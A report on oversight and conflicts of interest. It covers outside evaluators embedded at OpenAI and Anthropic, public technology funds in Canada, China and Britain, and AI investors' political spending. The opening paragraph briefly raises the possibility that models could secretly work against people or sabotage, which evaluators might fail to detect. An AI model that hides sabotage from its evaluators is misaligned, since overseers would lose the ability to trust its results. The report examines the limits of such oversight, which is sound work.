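OpenAI responds to critics by noting that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and says it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair defence of a first attempt that no law required, but readers may mistake a narrow test for proof that the models are safe. By 4 December, Apollo itself was saying that OpenAI's limits might prevent it from determining whether the models could secretly work against people, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo reports that it found no sabotage, what it couldn't examine will matter as much as that finding.

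### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. In the United States, the law lets examiners inspect a bank's books without its consent, and lets their agencies order changes, impose fines and remove executives. Lying to examiners is a crime. National banks fund this supervision through compulsory fees but can't dismiss their examiners. METR, by contrast, has no power to order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end METR's access.

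Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. Besides METR's lack of power, he cited its own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. These ties are hard to avoid because few people are qualified, as with the charities that fund AI safety. METR could still publish which of its embedded staff have such ties, or keep those people off the team.

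Team size is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Six people who stay for months can do much better, but they will still have to leave some material unread.

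The comparison favours METR in some respects. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors usually learn of a problem only after the regulator acts, whereas METR can publish its conclusions. If Anthropic stopped working with METR after a critical report, investors, journalists and Anthropic's own staff would notice, which would discourage the company from doing so. Legal powers also achieve little if regulators are slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

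METR's position depends on Anthropic continuing to care what those people think. A law could remove that dependence by giving evaluators a right of entry and funding them through a levy on AI companies, while leaving them free to publish.

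## Public technology funds in Canada, China and Britain

Paying AI evaluators with public money would not end conflicts of interest, because public funders have them too. Governments spend billions on new technology through special funds. In Canada, whistleblowers and auditors exposed a fund whose directors had voted on money for companies they had ties to. In China, the Communist Party's investigators detained managers of the national chip fund. In Britain, Parliament exempted a new research agency, which funds AI safety work among other things, from freedom of information law.

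### Why these funds are exposed

A public technology fund gives grants to companies, or buys shares in them, when their products are too risky or too far from sale for private investors. Ministers usually leave the choice of companies to a body at arm's length from government, run by people who know the industry. Few ministers can judge a battery or a chip design, and they might favour firms in their own constituencies. But people with the expertise to choose often own shares in start-ups, or run or advise them.

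Suppose a director of such a fund owns 10% of a battery start-up worth $20 million. If the start-up raises $5 million by selling new shares, her stake falls to 8% of a company worth $25 million, or $2 million. If it gets the $5 million as a non-repayable grant, she keeps her 10%, which could be worth up to $2.5 million. She can also gain by voting against an application from one of the start-up's competitors.

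### Sustainable Development Technology Canada

The Canadian Parliament created Sustainable Development Technology Canada in 2001 to fund technologies for climate, air, water and soil. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that oversaw the fund, said in a briefing for its head, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on the Public Accounts* (2024), that Parliament deliberately put people with industry expertise in charge. It conceded that this involved "somewhat of a trade-off" between oversight and independence.

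Sustainable Development Technology Canada funded clean technology rather than AI, but few funds have such a complete public record of their conflicts of interest. Staff of the Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament, read the records of every board meeting from March 2017 to December 2023. In that time the board approved 856 million Canadian dollars for 420 projects. Auditor General of Canada's *Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) describes how the fund usually decided on applications. The fund's staff examined an application with advice from two outside experts, a board committee screened it, and the full board of 15 directors voted.

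The cabinet appointed the chair and six other directors. A separate council of 15 members, meant to represent people, businesses and nonprofits in the field, appointed the other eight. The council stopped filling its vacancies in 2019, with the board's support, and by 2020 it had two members. Those two then appointed five directors, although the bylaws required at least five council members for a valid decision. One of the two was, for a time, the fund's outside lawyer. A partner at the recruitment firm that helped find directors was married to one of the fund's senior managers.

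The fund's conflict-of-interest rules looked strict. The law that created the fund barred directors from profiting from it. The fund's policy required directors to declare a conflict before they saw a project's papers, and to leave the room while the others discussed the project and voted.

The policy let directors own shares in companies the fund supported, but they could not trade those shares from the time they first heard about a project until three business days after the public announcement of the grant. Staff, who had no vote, could not invest in a funded company during its project or for five years afterwards. The fund's records showed that directors had investments in seven companies receiving its money, and one director earned consulting fees from another recipient. The fund had no register of directors' conflicts until 2022. It relied on directors to declare their conflicts again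 before each meeting and did not check these declarations against earlier ones.

### The whistleblowers and the audit

In January 2023 a whistleblower took complaints about the fund's finances and its treatment of staff to one of its directors. The board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm of the fund's outside lawyer to investigate. The government received the complaints in February and commissioned an accounting firm to look into them. In October, after the accountants reported that the fund had handled conflicts of interest inconsistently, the minister stopped it from approving new projects. The chair, Annette Verschuren, resigned in November, and the Auditor General began auditing the fund that autumn.

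A senior official from the department had regularly attended board meetings and received all the papers, but nobody had written down his role. The directors took his presence as the government's implicit agreement to their decisions, while the department says he was an observer with no authority over how the fund was run. His presence may therefore have made the directors less careful.

The audit, published on 4 June 2024, covered 16 projects that the whistleblowers had complained about and a representative sample of 42 others. The auditors judged ten of the 58 ineligible, mostly because they did not develop or demonstrate a new technology or because their promised environmental benefits were unreasonable. The board had approved $59 million for these ten. Four of them were in the sample, so the other six were among the projects the whistleblowers had complained about. About 38% of those projects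 were therefore ineligible, compared with about 10% of the sample.

From that 10%, the Auditor General estimated that about 16 of the 168 start-up and scale-up projects she had not examined were also ineligible. The sample had a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the true number could be anywhere from a few to 33.

The auditors also compared the minutes with the directors' declared conflicts. Directors had declared a conflict and stepped out 96 times. In 90 other cases, the records showed that somebody had broken the conflict-of-interest policy.

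| Type of funding | Money approved | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 relief payments | $11.9 million | 63 |
| Seed grants for very young companies | $1.2 million | 12 |
| Start-up projects | $24.8 million | 10 |
| Scale-up projects | $33.0 million | 4 |
| Grants to build networks of partners | $5.0 million | 1 |
| All types | $75.9 million | 90 |

The relief payments account for 70% of the cases but only 16% of the money. They came from two votes, in 2020 and 2021, to increase payments to companies across the fund's portfolio, and nobody left the room for either vote. Two of the other 27 cases involved an outside reviewer with a stake in a competing application. The rest involved directors who, according to the minutes, voted on projects after declaring a conflict.

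Directors disputed about a third of the 90 cases. Some said the minutes were wrong, and others said their conflict had ended before the vote. The minutes may well contain mistakes, but the directors could have corrected them at the next meeting and did not. The Logic reported that the fund accepted the findings but said its checks had been more thorough than its records suggested. If so, the fund lacked the evidence to defend itself because it kept poor records.

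The two findings overlap less than the political debate suggested. Only two of the ten ineligible projects, together worth $12 million, were among the 90 cases. The auditors found no business or technical reason to call the other projects in those cases ineligible, and could not tell whether the votes would have gone differently if the directors had left. The House of Commons public accounts committee added a third complaint, about $259 million for 96 projects in which directors "held conflicts of interest". The number of projects matches the 96 times that directors followed the policy. Directors have less reason to declare a conflict if they expect the same criticism whether or not they leave the room.

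### The ruling on the chair

Verschuren founded, ran and owned most of NRStor, an energy storage company that already had a grant from the fund when the government appointed her in 2019. She was also an unpaid board member of two nonprofit accelerators, which help young companies and could nominate them for the fund's seed grants. She had declared NRStor before her appointment, and the Ethics Commissioner's office told her she could take the job if she recused herself when necessary.

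The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Verschuren Report*, published in July 2024, records 14 occasions when Verschuren left the room when a start-up or scale-up project came up, including one because the applicant competed with NRStor. But the board approved seed grants as a block with routine business such as the previous minutes, and directors with a conflict stayed in the meeting and noted that they were abstaining on a particular company. Verschuren abstained in this way at four meetings on companies her accelerators had nominated, but the minutes of four other meetings record no abstention.

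She argued that abstaining had the same effect as leaving, because nobody discussed the seed grants. The Commissioner disagreed, finding that the law required her to leave so that colleagues could object freely, and that abstaining on one company in a block vote could not change the result for that company. His ruling applies equally to a chief executive who stays in the room while others negotiate.

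The relief payments were the more serious matter. Verschuren proposed both motions, knowing that NRStor would benefit, and the company received $217,661. The fund's lawyer had advised before the 2020 vote that nobody needed to recuse themselves because every company would get the same percentage. Verschuren relied on two exemptions in Canadian law, one for decisions "of general application" and one for those that affect an official as one of a "broad class of persons". The Commissioner ruled that the 118 companies paid in 2020 were a specific, identifiable group. He cited for comparison an Ontario ruling that 20,000 members of farm organisations were a broad class and an Alberta ruling that 34 electricity retailers were not.

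He found that she had broken the law by taking part in the votes, and that bad legal advice did not excuse her. He accepted that she had believed she was acting properly. The fund's managers had come up with the idea for the payments, and he found no evidence that she had tried to influence her colleagues. NRStor had put more of its own money into the project than the fund did, so the payments reduced its costs and did not go to her personally.

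The board could have acted just as quickly and obeyed the law by approving the relief formula for companies without ties to directors, then considering the other companies one at a time while the directors concerned were out of the room.

### Closure and recovery

On the day the audit was published, the government announced that it would close the fund and move its work to the National Research Council, a government agency. It replaced the board with three people chosen for experience in governance rather than clean technology. Staff moved to the Council in February 2025. The Council's replacement programme has $150 million over three years and cannot support the larger projects that the fund could, according to The Logic.

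The freeze on new projects also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. The government expected to lift it by the end of 2023, but it lasted about eight months. In October 2024, some start-ups were still waiting for money they had earned by reaching agreed milestones, according to BetaKit's *SDTC funding flowing again*. The government was asked how many applicants went bankrupt during the freeze. It replied on 2 December 2026 that it "does not hold records", according to Gunn Reid's *Ottawa can't say how many clean-tech firms went bankrupt*. She writes for Rebel News, a conservative outlet that campaigned against the fund, but the reply she quotes is an official answer to Parliament.

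The government has recovered little of the disputed money. A later review of the fund's projects, with help from three outside parties, identified only five ineligible ones, worth $34 million. The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said the recipients had acted in good faith and pursuing them was unlikely to succeed, according to Juno News' *Liberals won’t retrieve $34M paid to ineligible ‘green slush fund’ projects*. Her legal point is reasonable, because if the fund's board approved a project that an honest applicant had described accurately, the mistake was the board's. The public accounts committee had unanimously asked for the money back in 2024, but it later voted 5–4 against a motion to recover the $34 million, as Juno News' *Liberals vote down bid to recover $34M in ‘green slush fund’* reported. The department is still trying to recover money from two recipients.

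Neither the auditors nor the accountants found evidence of fraud. In 2024 the House of Commons ordered the government to hand over the fund's documents for the federal police, and a dispute about missing papers stalled the House's business that autumn. The police collected four batches of records and returned them unread in July 2026, saying that reviewing them could have raised concerns under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to Gunn Reid, in *RCMP never reviewed ‘green slush fund’ documents Parliament ordered*, they relied instead on published reports and public allegations and closed the file for lack of evidence. This doesn't rule out a crime that only the unread documents would have shown, but there is no public evidence of one.

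Closing the fund also weakened public access to its records. Rebel News' *SDTC paid $1 million for 'crisis management' lawyers* reports that the government admitted nobody took over the fund's duties in investigations by the Information Commissioner, who enforces the access to information law. The national archive now holds the records and has inherited two unanswered requests.

### China's chip fund

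China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, is many times larger. The government set it up in 2014 to reduce the country's dependence on foreign semiconductors, which are essential for AI, phones and weapons. It raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) in its first phase and 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) in its second, in 2019. Most of the money came from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies.

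The Big Fund buys shares instead of giving grants. Sino IC Capital, a management firm partly owned by an arm of the state-run China Development Bank, looked for chip companies, vetted them and negotiated the purchases. The fund usually took minority stakes and planned to sell them later. Other investors took its backing as a sign that the state wanted a company to succeed, so someone who knew about a purchase in advance could have profited by buying shares first. Outsiders could see the finished deals, but not the list of rejected companies, the managers' declarations of interest or the reasons for the prices paid.

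In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of Sino IC Capital. In August it named three more people from the management firm. The commission described the suspected offences as serious violations of discipline or law, a standard phrase that doesn't specify the alleged conduct.

Far more is public about Zhao Weiguo, whom the authorities detained around the same time. He was chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate owned 51% by Tsinghua University and 49% by Zhao's own company. He did not work for the Big Fund, but it had invested in two of Unigroup's main chip businesses. Unigroup borrowed heavily to expand and defaulted on its debts in 2020. In March 2023 the anti-corruption commission accused Zhao of treating a state company as his private domain. It said he had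 handed profitable business to relatives and friends and bought goods from their companies at inflated prices.

In May 2025 a court in Jilin province convicted him of embezzlement and other offences. It found that he had illegally taken state assets worth about 470 million yuan ($65 million) and that his favours to associates had cost the state about 890 million yuan more. The court gave him a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts normally commute to life in prison.

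If the findings are right, this was large-scale self-dealing, far more serious than anything the Canadian auditors found. But outsiders can't check them. Chinese courts rarely acquit, and the authorities have not published the contracts or the evidence. Zhao had also made powerful enemies, so the authorities may have had other reasons to prosecute him even if he was guilty. In December 2021 his company publicly accused the people restructuring Unigroup of undervaluing its assets by more than 73 billion yuan, which Unigroup denied.

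Much less is public about the Big Fund's own managers than about Zhao. The public record doesn't show which investments were corrupt, if any, or how much the fund lost. China still depended on foreign technology for its most advanced chips when the investigations took place, so some observers saw them partly as punishment for slow progress. A poor investment can result from bribery, bad judgement or bad luck, and outsiders can't tell which without the fund's files.

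The government responded by setting up a third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about a third of it from six large state banks. The third phase has since divided much of its capital between separate funds with different managers, so Sino IC Capital no longer makes nearly all the investment decisions. One of these funds, set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, invests in AI. Splitting the money limits what one corrupt manager can do and lets the state compare managers' results. It also means there are more people to supervise, and the public still can't see their declarations of interest.

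### Britain's research agency

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began work in 2023 with £800 million. It is modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency. ARIA hires programme directors for a few years and gives them wide freedom to choose projects, many of which it expects to fail. One programme, Safeguarded AI, launched with £59 million to develop AI systems whose safety people can check with mathematical proofs.

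Most British public bodies must answer freedom of information requests. The 2022 law that created ARIA exempted it from this duty and from many of the rules on public purchasing. Ministers argued that a small agency should spend its time on research rather than paperwork, and that scientists would take bolder risks if they were not worried about how each failure would look. They also pointed out that the department that sponsors ARIA and the universities ARIA funds would still have to answer requests.

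The Information Commissioner, the Campaign for Freedom of Information and opposition MPs objected to ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Critics noted that DARPA is subject to the American equivalent and received only a few dozen requests a year. British law already lets public bodies withhold trade secrets and refuse requests that would take too long to answer, which for most bodies means more than 18 hours of searching. Fifty requests a year at that limit would take 900 hours, about half of one employee's working year. Checking and redacting documents would add to that, and ARIA might attract more requests than DARPA, but the saving is still small for an agency with hundreds of millions of pounds to spend.

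The argument about fear of failure is stronger, because a journalist could make a sensible gamble look foolish by publishing one sceptical email. But the exemption also covers correspondence about who suggested a grant, which staff knew the applicant and whether anyone stepped aside from the decision. ARIA's first chair, Matt Clifford, co-founded a company that invests in start-ups, and programme directors come from the fields they fund, so the agency has the same problem with conflicts of interest as the Canadian fund.

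ARIA publishes its calls for proposals, the teams it funds and the reasoning behind its programmes. Parliament also receives its annual report and accounts, which the National Audit Office audits and which must disclose related-party transactions. Outsiders can therefore learn more about where ARIA's money goes than about where the Big Fund's does, but they can't see rejected applications or ask how ARIA handled a particular conflict of interest. They can't ask a private company that receives a grant either, because freedom of information law does not normally cover private companies.

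### What each safeguard cost in speed

Canada's access to information law covered its fund, but the scandal began with a whistleblower. Requests work best when somebody already knows what to ask for, and the fund kept poor records. The auditors were useful because they could read everything, but the public did not get the full account until 16 months after the first complaint and more than four years after the first relief vote. The freeze caused most of the delay for companies. The government imposed it because it could not tell good projects from bad ones. A reliable register of conflicts, kept from the beginning, would have let it suspend only the doubtful projects.

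In China, the party's investigators acted against the fund's managers without waiting for a public complaint or a published audit. They could detain people immediately, but the first court outcome in the Zhao case took almost three years. It is not clear how far the investigations slowed the fund's investments. Secrecy may also make honest managers reluctant to approve any risky deal, because they learn that the party sometimes punishes people but not which conduct to avoid.

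Britain's exemption saves ARIA some time every year but removes a check that it might need only once. Parliament could preserve most of that time saving by requiring ARIA to publish, with each grant, whether anyone involved had declared a conflict and, if so, who made the decision in their place. Recording this would take a programme director a few minutes, and auditors would not have to reconstruct it from meeting minutes years later.

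## AI investors and politicians: World Liberty Financial and Leading the Future

Politicians who set AI policy can have conflicts of interest, just like the directors of a technology fund. In the United States, AI investors can get money to them mainly by doing business with their family companies, often without telling the public, or by paying for election campaigning, which must be partly disclosed under federal law. In January 2025 an investment vehicle backed by an Abu Dhabi sheikh who wanted American AI chips agreed to buy almost half of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump co-owns. Later that year OpenAI's president and one of the company's investors began funding Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules.

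### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a longtime business associate, and Witkoff's sons. By the end of October it had sold only $2.7 million of its digital coins, against a goal of $300 million, according to the investigations reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*. Sales rose sharply when Trump won the election. Trump named Steve Witkoff his Middle East envoy, and Witkoff soon travelled to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and met Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

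Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. Tahnoon backed companies called Aryam Investment 1, which appeared in Delaware and Abu Dhabi about a week after Witkoff's trip, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan June 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats that relies mainly on press investigations.

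On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Trump's son Eric signed an agreement to sell Aryam 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The public learned of the deal a year later, when the *Wall Street Journal* obtained company documents. IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026) gives the *Journal*'s breakdown of the first $250 million: $187 million for Trump family entities, $31 million for Witkoff family entities and $31 million for an entity linked to two other founders. Two G42 executives joined World Liberty's five-member board.

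Aryam received no right to the proceeds of future coin sales, which were World Liberty's only revenue at the time. Aryam was therefore paying either for products that did not exist yet or for something other than a financial return. World Liberty announced a new product that March, which supports the first, innocent explanation.

### The payment to Binance

The new product was USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital currency designed to keep a value of one dollar. The issuer gives customers one coin for each dollar, invests the dollars, and keeps the interest until someone cashes in the coins. In early May 2025 Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange.

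Binance still held the coins in July. The Senate Democrats quote a Bloomberg estimate that the coins would earn about $80 million a year at 4% interest, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

The payment also gave Tahnoon a conflict of interest. He chaired the fund that chose the coin, and his own vehicle, Aryam, had agreed to buy 49% of the company behind it. If that stake covered the stablecoin business, about $39 million of the yearly interest would go to Aryam. Outsiders couldn't see the conflict because the stake was still secret. MGX said it chose USD1 by comparing several stablecoins on business suitability, backing assets and compliance history.

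### The chips

American companies need a government licence to export the most advanced AI chips to many countries. The Biden administration had limited sales to the UAE because it feared that China would get the chips or be able to use them. The Trump administration changed this policy in stages.

| Date | Event | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | $500 million | Company documents seen by the *Journal*; World Liberty confirmed the deal |
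| Early May 2025 | MGX chooses USD1 to invest in Binance | $2 billion | Public announcement |
| Mid-May 2025 | The US and the UAE agree a framework for chip exports | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Public announcement; press reports of the numbers |
| November 2025 | The US Commerce Department lets G42 buy chips | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Commerce Department statement |
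| 30 June 2026 | Trump's financial disclosure lists his proceeds from selling part of World Liberty | Nearly $263 million | Government ethics filing |
| 10 July 2026 | G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer need licences for advanced chips | No total in the rule | Published regulation |

The law firm Steptoe notes that the two companies' approval expires in April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. Under the July rule, the department will also "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, so the rule helps two organisations that Tahnoon chairs. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the official reasons, which include military cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls. It also cites a defence partnership from September 2024, when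 Joe Biden was president.

### What the evidence shows

*White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) reports that World Liberty's spokesman said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale to Aryam, and called any claim linking it to chip policy "100% false". The White House said Trump had no conflicts of interest because his children manage his assets in a trust. Eric Trump said the deal gave neither side influence over policy. A person familiar with Tahnoon's investment said nobody had discussed it with the president.

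Nobody has shown that the UAE got chips in return for money. The *New York Times* investigated both the Binance payment and the chip deal and found "no evidence" that one was explicitly offered for the other, according to a passage quoted in Mediaite's *NYT Bombshell*. The Senate Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE, including Trump's pardon of Binance's founder, but some of them are weak evidence of an exchange. For example, the administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports to many countries, so other countries gained too. The UAE had also sought chips before the Aryam deal, and the administration had its own reasons to want Emirati investment.

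The conflict of interest is much better established. Trump profited from a sale to a foreign official whose company needed a decision from Trump's government. The trust doesn't remove that interest, because Trump still benefits from it and knows what it holds, and his children are the trustees. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2026, he confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said, "I know nothing about it." When asked whether foreign investors might think they were buying influence, he answered, "I don't know."

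If Trump didn't know about the stake in May 2025, it can't have influenced the framework he announced that month, although the MGX payment was already public. Ignorance is a poor defence of the July 2026 rule, because the *Journal* had revealed the stake by then and the ethics office had released Trump's own disclosure ten days before the rule. Trump's proceeds, as reported in *Inside Trump's $1.4 billion crypto empire* (Grigera Naón, 2026), were about $76 million more than his family's known share of the first payment, so some of the second payment probably reached him too.

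### The rules and their gaps

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to work on a matter in which they, their spouse or their minor child have a financial interest. It exempts the president and vice-president, since a president can't step aside from a large part of the job. Trump made a similar point when he said that a conflict was unavoidable "because the president is all-encompassing". This is a reason not to require recusal, but he could still sell his stake.

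The law does cover Witkoff, but it doesn't count his sons' shares because they are adults. Broader ethics rules also discourage officials from helping relatives. Business Standard's *A tale of two deals* reports that Witkoff argued for giving the UAE access to chips while his family's company was getting Emirati money. The White House says he has since divested from World Liberty.

Officials who would otherwise have to recuse themselves can get a waiver if the administration decides their financial interest is too small to affect their work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and crypto, received waivers for both fields and took part in the chip negotiations with the UAE. According to Raw Story's *Exposed*, which summarises the *New York Times*, some of his actions could have violated the law without a waiver. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, later sold their remaining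 stake in an AI company. Selling first would have been a stronger safeguard, since a waiver leaves the decision to an administration that already wants the adviser.

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause bars federal officeholders from taking gifts or payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. A second clause bars the president from taking payments beyond his salary from the federal government or US states, so it has little bearing on Emirati money. Lawyers disagree over whether the foreign clause covers a private share sale, and a court would also have to decide whether Aryam counts as a foreign state. Lawsuits over Trump's hotels raised some of these questions in his first term, but the Supreme Court ended two of the suits in 2021 without resolving the questions because he had left office.

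In October 2026 a shareholder of Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf over the Aryam and Binance deals, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Circle says it did not authorise the suit. The case may get further than earlier ones because a competitor can at least argue that the payments cost it business, whereas an ordinary citizen would struggle to show any harm.

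American foreign bribery law doesn't cover this case either, because it punishes Americans who bribe foreign officials, and here the money came from abroad. Ordinary bribery law covers payments to American officials, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the money was in exchange for an official act. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have broad immunity for official acts makes that harder.

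Federal law also bans foreigners such as Tahnoon from donating to American campaigns and inaugurations, but the ban did not prevent his investment vehicle from agreeing to pay $500 million for part of Trump's company.

Disclosure was late and incomplete. Trump's form lists his sales of World Liberty equity but does not name the buyers, as the newsletter writer Molly White pointed out. Without the leak to the *Journal*, readers of the form would have seen a large sum but not that it came from Abu Dhabi. Congress could require presidents to name the buyers in sales above a certain size.

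Congress may learn more once Democrats take control in January 2027. The incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, Robert Garcia, has promised to investigate "Trump crypto schemes", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026). The White House calls the plans a "witch hunt". Investigators could subpoena messages between World Liberty, G42 and the officials who negotiated over chips, which would be far better evidence than the order of events.

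### Leading the Future and its rivals

Political donations leave a clearer record. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports a single national AI standard that would override state laws and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

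Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Brockman, who owns a large stake in OpenAI, has said that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

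The main rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave at least $40 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
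| Candidates elected to Congress | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's success rate is flattering because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

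The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Bores, who wrote the state's AI regulation law, lost in June even though more AI money was spent supporting him than opposing him. Leading the Future may have contributed to his defeat, but its spending alone doesn't show that it did. Two committees linked to the group did worse in South Carolina, where they spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat her party had expected to keep.

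Winning candidates don't always follow their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules. But it can achieve a lot without controlling most politicians. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators are enough to block a bill.

Anthropic has a commercial interest too. Stricter rules would restrict its own models, but they could also burden smaller competitors that can't afford the same compliance staff. Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. This is a real limit, but a gift that covers other costs leaves more of other donors' money available for campaigning.

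### What voters could see

Voters and OpenAI's employees could look up the Brockmans' and Andreessen Horowitz's donations. Many of the employees objected after the Bores race, and Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor who was Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, also said he would not give again. Disclosure worked in these cases because some of the people who read about the donations could pressure the donors.

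*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, runs issue advertisements without having to name its donors. The article adds that the groups calling for tougher rules have a transparency problem of their own. Anthropic's gifts to Public First's nonprofit are public because Anthropic announced them. If a nonprofit passes money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings generally name only the nonprofit.

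Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

A super PAC can also avoid naming its donors until after the vote if it raises its first money in the last weeks of a campaign. Building the Future, one of the two committees that backed Graham, was a new super PAC that entered her race in the final weeks.
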